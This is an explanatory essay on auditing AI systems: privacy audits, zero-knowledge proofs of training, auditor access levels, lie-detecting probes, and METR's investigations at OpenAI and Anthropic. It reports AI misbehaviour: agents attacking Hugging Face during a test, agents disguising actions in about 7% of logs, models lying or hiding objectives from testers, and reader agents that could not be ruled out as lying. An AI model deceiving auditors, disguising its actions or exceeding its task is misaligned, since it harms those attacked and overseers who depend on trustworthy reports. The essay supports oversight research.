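An auditor who asks enough questions can judge the medical claim true or false, because it is about an average. A claim of differential privacy covers every possible person and every possible result, so a single counterexample refutes it. If an attack fails, an attack on another record or with a better guessing rule might have succeeded. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) therefore treats a failed attack as inconclusive, "never a certificate of privacy".

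Rare leaks are particularly hard for an audit to detect. Suppose a training procedure publishes its whole dataset one time in 1,000. This breaks a differential privacy promise with δ = 0.00001, but an auditor who ran the procedure 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (own calculation).

A dishonest developer can hide a privacy leak from a black-box audit. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* proves that every private training method has a counterpart that reveals the training data to anyone with a secret key, yet no feasible black-box test can tell the two methods apart. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. More queries would not help the auditor, because it would still lack the key.

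Looking inside the software makes errors easier to find. Real privacy software chains many components together, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a "privacy debugger" that uses some knowledge of how these chains work inside. To guarantee that a privacy claim is true, the auditor needs evidence about the training itself.

### Proving that the training was private

Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system by Shamsabadi and colleagues, lets a developer prove in zero knowledge that it trained a model with DP-SGD. The proof must cover nearly every step of the training, and it took about 100 hours for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

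*Efficient Public Verification* reduces this to about three hours on a laptop by changing the training method. For some simple models, the training error is shaped like a bowl. Checking that the surface is almost level at a point is enough to confirm that the point is close to the bottom, without retracing the path that led to it. The developer finds the bottom of each bowl in a series and adds noise each time. With 60,000 examples there are 16 bowls (own calculation from the published formula), and the proof has to check each example's pull on the model only once. The guarantee does not extend to chat assistants, because their training error is not shaped like a bowl.

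Both systems let the developer choose the training data. Luck and colleagues see this as the central difficulty with Confidential-DPproof, and suggest having the developer prove that each record carries one individual's digital signature. The auditor would also need to know that nobody had signed more than one record. If the developer promises ε = 1 for each record and a patient contributed five conversations, the patient's ε could be as high as 5. The patient's data could then make a result up to 148 times as likely, instead of 2.7 times (own calculation, with δ = 0). A proof about one training run also does not cover an earlier model that the developer trained on the same conversations without noise.

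### Who supplies the noise

The noise in a private model has to stay secret permanently, whereas a lottery can publish its seed once the draw is over. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. If a hospital adds 3 to its count of patients with a rare disease and publishes 123, a reader who knows about the 3 can work out that the true count is 120. Giving an auditor the seed, which helps in most other checks, would therefore break the privacy promise.

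The developer cannot be left to choose the noise alone, because it could choose almost none to get a more accurate model. An ordinary proof does not rule this out, because zero is a possible draw from the usual noise distribution. A proof that the developer added "a possible value" would be valid even if it had added nothing. *VDDP* (2025) argues more generally that ordinary soundness is too weak for a procedure with many valid outputs.

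The solution is a version of the coin toss by telephone in which only the developer learns the result. The developer commits to a string of secret random bits, and the auditor or a public beacon then supplies a second string. The developer combines the two, converts the result into noise by a fixed rule, and proves in zero knowledge that it did so. Outsiders cannot compute the noise because they never see the developer's string. With a beacon, the public could also check the record, but the software behind the three-hour figure does not yet support this.

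The proof must also show that the noise was large enough. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) says that users need assurance about the distribution of the noise, the limit on one person's influence, and the total privacy budget (the ε and δ that the developer may use up). Common noise methods are awkward to express in the arithmetic that such proofs require, so *VDDP* produces its coin tosses with a pseudorandom function chosen for efficiency. *PAC to the Future* (2026), which deals with a related kind of privacy, has to hide even the settings that determine the noise. The server publishes only a fingerprint of these settings and proves that it computed and used them correctly.

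These proofs might not have caught the error in Backpropagation Clipping, because the formula for the noise was wrong, even though the program added the noise it required. Before relying on such a proof, a regulator should have someone attack the same training procedure with planted records, using a small model on which a thousand runs are feasible.

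## Deciding what access the auditor needs

An ordinary account is enough to estimate how often a chat assistant gives harmful answers, but it cannot show whether the developer added the promised noise in training. Every further kind of access costs the developer some secrecy and the auditor some time. A regulator therefore has reason to demand the least access that can support the claim:

| Claim | Least access | Why less is not enough |
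|---|---|---|
| The service's average failure rate is below a limit, assuming the developer does not recognise the auditor | Queries from ordinary accounts | Without answers there is nothing to mark |
| A particular short answer is very unlikely | Output probabilities | A rare answer takes thousands of runs to observe |
| The developer's record of a run is accurate | Seed access | A second run can differ by chance |
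| The test questions are typical of what the public asks | Logs of real use | The auditor sees only its own conversations |
| The answers came from the declared model | Weights and activations, or a proof or attested chip that replaces them | Another model can give similar answers |
| Training protected each person's data | Training records, or a proof of the training | A leak can escape every feasible black-box test |
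| The company follows its own safety procedures | Staff and premises | Answers do not show who can switch off a filter |

Output probabilities are most useful when there are few possible answers. Suppose the assistant can answer the paracetamol question only with "yes" or "no", and says "yes" one time in 10,000. An auditor who sees the probabilities can read that figure from a single run, while one who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one "yes" (own calculation). The advantage mostly disappears with free text, because the same bad advice can be worded in countless ways.

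Checking the medical claim requires several kinds of access, because its soundness error has to hold whatever the developer does. The auditor needs logs to draw real questions from, seeds to repeat runs, and either the weights or a proof that the committed model produced the answers. The auditor does not need training records.

A contract can give an auditor access to a model without providing data or computing power. Angell and colleagues, for instance, repeatedly sampled each model, collecting more than three million answers per model. An auditor with the weights but only a few hours on a chip could not have repeated this.

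### What access, data and computing power each add

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far access, data and computing power can replace one another. Its simulated auditor is a small neural network, called a probe, which takes the information the auditor is allowed to have about a model and returns a verdict. The study varies the number of queries, the size of the probe (representing computing power) and the depth of access. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level provides the scores or probabilities behind the answer. After that come the activations, which are the numbers the model's successive layers compute to produce the answer. Access to activations starts with the layers nearest the output and extends to earlier ones.

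They gave the probe three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated how far a model's average predictions for two groups differed. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this, with gaps ranging from narrow to wide, and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate.
- **Manipulation.** The probe judged whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The false response always reversed the model's decision, but came from a similar input and had a similar score. This task used 1,500 small classifiers.
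- **Lies.** The probe judged whether a language model's reply was a lie. The four models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, had 24 to 72 billion weights. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right.

The table shows the effect of increasing each resource. The fairness row gives the fall in average error, in percentage points, and the other rows give the change in AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

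| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 to 3 points | 4 to 10 points, for probes of moderate size or larger | 2 to 10 points |
| Manipulation | From 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, then at most 0.01 per layer | 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

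(The 0.69 is an own calculation that adds up the average gains from each level of access.)

Access beyond the model's outputs adds little to the fairness estimate, because the gap is a difference between two averages that the auditor can calculate from the outputs. The medical claim is also about an average of outputs. In the manipulation task, however, a probe given only the model's decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. The first layer, nearest the input, added 0.05 in that task, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard.

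More transcripts could nearly make up for missing activations when the auditor was detecting lies. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations. With both the larger sample and activations, it was 0.98. A developer who refuses to reveal activations could therefore offer thirty times as many transcripts, and the auditor would detect lies almost as well. But how well this substitution works depends on the model. Full access added 0.21 to the AUC for Mistral's model and only 0.08 for Google's, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

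The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. With all the data and full access, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on average. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the probes performed close to chance for two of the models. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, plausibly because the probe learned details specific to the lies in its training set.

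### What the simulated auditors leave out

Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on examples whose true answers were known. The fairness probe was trained on 1,155 classifiers with measured gaps, while an auditor usually has one system and does not know the true answer for it. Goyal and colleagues present the method as a tool for researchers in controlled conditions, whose results could inform rules on access. They also note that another method might do better with the same resources. But their charts of the trade-offs show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look better than they are, just as picking a favourable seed would.

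The simulated auditors see activations but not the weights, which matters most for detecting manipulation. An auditor with the weights could run the query through the model and compare its response with the reported one. This would expose every false response in that experiment. With a randomised assistant, the auditor would also need the seed. The AUC of 0.69 therefore shows what an auditor can infer from activations supplied by the developer, but is little evidence of how well seed replay with a trusted copy of the model would work.

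The simulated developer is simple too. It substitutes the real response and activations from another input, and does not try to forge activations or learn what the probe looks for. The classifiers take only five numbers as input and involve no random choices. The experiment also leaves out documents, logs and interviews, and the auditor cannot choose each question based on earlier answers.

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. The new results support this for manipulation and lies, but not for fairness. But the fairness result assumes that the answers are real, and the manipulation task shows that a black-box auditor can do little to check this. Auditors therefore need more than queries for most audits of a developer who might cheat, though undeclared questions and canary items give a black-box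 auditor some protection.

Other evidence on whether more access helps auditors is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to queries did not. They also cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used activations were only slightly better than those that used the text.

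### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want access to increase with the confidence that an audit is supposed to give. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable models:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about one system | Best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
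| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a broader view of the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information an auditor needs depends on the level and scope of the audit, and can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a safe component does not guarantee a safe system. For example, a model might pass every test while the company uses a less safe version internally.

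Meeting the soundness error in the medical claim requires ruling out deception, as AAL-4 does, but only about a single rate. Commitments, random challenges and proofs can come fairly close to this. Nobody yet knows how to rule out deception about everything a large company does.

### Two investigations inside developers

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms on which outsiders examined the incident. Two employees from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions to answer. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company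 had investigated.

Within those limits, the investigators had deep access. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers. Nor could they search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset.

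The first set of transcripts shows why it matters who draws the sample. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They estimated that they had transcripts for the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. They substantially revised their report as the data improved.

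Computing power was another constraint. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI let them process 40 million tokens a minute at first and 400 million by the last visit. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the attackers. Using another company's model would have removed this conflict of interest, but confidential transcripts might then have had to leave the building. METR reports that the agents it used made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that its own agents lied.

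The logs were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised at least one of their actions, although the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. An auditor who relies on logs therefore has to check whether the system under audit could have written to the logs.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see which parts caused the behaviour.

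METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 at OpenAI (own calculation).

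The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and state which findings depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

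Readers of the second report therefore have to trust METR's judgement more, although METR saw more. This is awkward where the evidence has several plausible readings, and METR and Anthropic's researchers agree that much of it does. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, and outsiders cannot check. If an auditor instead publishes the number of harmful answers and the sampling procedure, outsiders can at least recalculate the error rates without seeing patients' messages.

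### Developers' reasons for refusing access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all the information relevant to its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions with supporting evidence. In October 2026 the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's. For an assistant that handles medical questions, user privacy is a third reason for withholding some information.

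These risks are real, but limiting auditors to queries does not eliminate them. Goyal and colleagues point to research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a copy. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies also routinely share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. The terms of access can therefore address most objections without denying access.

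Developers usually protect trade secrets with a non-disclosure agreement that lets a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The Illinois audit law allows a similar arrangement. Zero-knowledge proofs can reveal even less, and an auditor can run its own tests on weights that stay sealed inside attested hardware. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. Given METR's experience with AI readers, an auditor would have to check these summaries against a random sample of the originals, perhaps by having a neutral third party read the sample.

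Privacy is harder to protect in the medical audit because physicians have to read what patients wrote. NoCherry disguises each item separately, so the auditor can limit the exposure by opening only the messages it draws. If the physicians read them on the developer's premises, under the same duty of confidentiality as in a clinic, the developer never has to send out a copy. Removing names is reasonable, but removing symptoms or earlier messages could change the assistant's answers and spoil the test.

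Security is the best reason for refusing to give the auditor a copy of the weights, since a thief could use the model without the developer's safeguards. It is a weak reason for refusing to let the auditor run tests on the developer's own machines. The results can also be dangerous, because a technique that finds the part of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests could help someone disable that part. The auditor may therefore have to give such details only to the regulator.

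If a developer still refuses access, the auditor can certify a narrower claim. Without logs, for instance, it could certify the failure rate on questions from volunteers. It should not certify the original claim with the refusal mentioned only in an appendix.

### Whether tests of behaviour are enough

More access will not solve the problem if the available methods cannot establish what the law requires. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and cannot cause a catastrophe. Auditors mostly respond by testing the model's behaviour. But a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that has none, so the record cannot help auditors tell them apart.

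Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, but they object to relying on them for claims that something is absent. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access needed to produce the evidence each one calls for with the access outside evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. For each of the seven they discuss in detail, that access was not enough for at least one claim. The comparison depends partly on their judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the primary text. It also predates arrangements such as METR's at Anthropic.

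They propose adding evidence from inside the model, in a voluntary trial. For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", the developer would supply

- a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads from the activations whether a request is of the forbidden kind;
- an activation-patching result, which alters internal parts of the model to find those that cause the refusal;
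- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

The auditor would repeat all three inside sealed hardware, compare the results with minimum scores set beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest models.

They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence could be just as fragile while looking more scientific. They hope that three independent methods are less likely to mislead together than one alone. Goyal and colleagues' results show that the danger is real. Their lie detectors would easily have passed the proposed minimum AUC of 0.95 on familiar lies but failed it badly on unfamiliar ones. The minimum therefore protects the public only if the auditor tests the detectors on kinds of deception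 that the developer did not anticipate.

As with model graders, most of the responses an accurate probe flags can be false alarms. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and also flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 flagged responses would be honest (own calculation).

A regulator can usually replace a claim about what a model is like inside with a claim about what it does in use, which is the best reply to Seth and Sankarapu. The medical claim is about what the assistant does in use, so it would remain true even if the assistant had a strange hidden objective that never led to harmful answers. Because the auditor draws real messages with their full context, the model cannot detect the test.

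This reply works for harms that are frequent enough to count. It fails for a catastrophe that must not happen even once, because no number of clean runs can rule one out, and the situation that triggers the harm may not have occurred yet. For such cases, some researchers would restrict what the system can do, to limit the damage if the model misbehaves, and an auditor can test those restrictions. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such tests establish safety only while the restrictions hold, whereas laws often concern the model itself.

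The practical disagreement is smaller than their title suggests. They would have legislators distinguish the two kinds of claim, and would narrow what the law demands if the internal evidence turned out to be unreliable. Cotra (2026) identifies an earlier obstacle in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, says companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring the risk. For now, an auditor can report its findings and its interpretation of the evidence, but it has no precise claim to certify.

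### What the audit report must disclose

Two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence, so the report has to let readers tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues want a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For the medical claim, the report should include at least the following:

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
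| Claim and result | The full wording, the version tested, the number of answers and failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate |
| Access | What the auditor received, what it requested and did not get, who ran the system and who selected the data |
| Exclusions | Follow-up questions, deliberate attacks, and any users or kinds of message missing from the logs |
| Errors | The completeness and soundness errors with their assumptions, the physicians' rate of disagreement, and the chance of missing a substituted model |
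| Earlier attempts | Every failed, abandoned or repeated audit of the same claim |
| Redactions | What kind of material the developer removed, its reason, and whether the verdict depends on it |
| Money | Fees, free services, shareholdings and other business between the parties |
| Validity | The expiry date and the changes that end the certificate sooner |

Readers need the other rows to interpret the first. "Nine failures in 530 answers" is a pass under the plan described earlier, but it is much weaker evidence of compliance if the developer supplied the questions or if this was the tenth attempt. If the verdict depends on several checks, such as a test of the committed system followed by a check on the public service, the report should also give their combined error.

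METR's reports offer useful models for the row on redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that it describes every redaction important to its conclusions. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced the conclusions, and says it did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Readers can tell that METR saw the evidence but did not endorse withholding it. Where the public version must omit something important, Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

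A statement that the developer paid nothing does not establish independence. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it disclosed the $400,000 in credits. It also disclosed that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. METR acknowledges that this pressure affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions.

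An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, a regulator could collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors. The audit report would then name the regulator as the paying client, but would still list any credits, equipment or staff time the developer provided.
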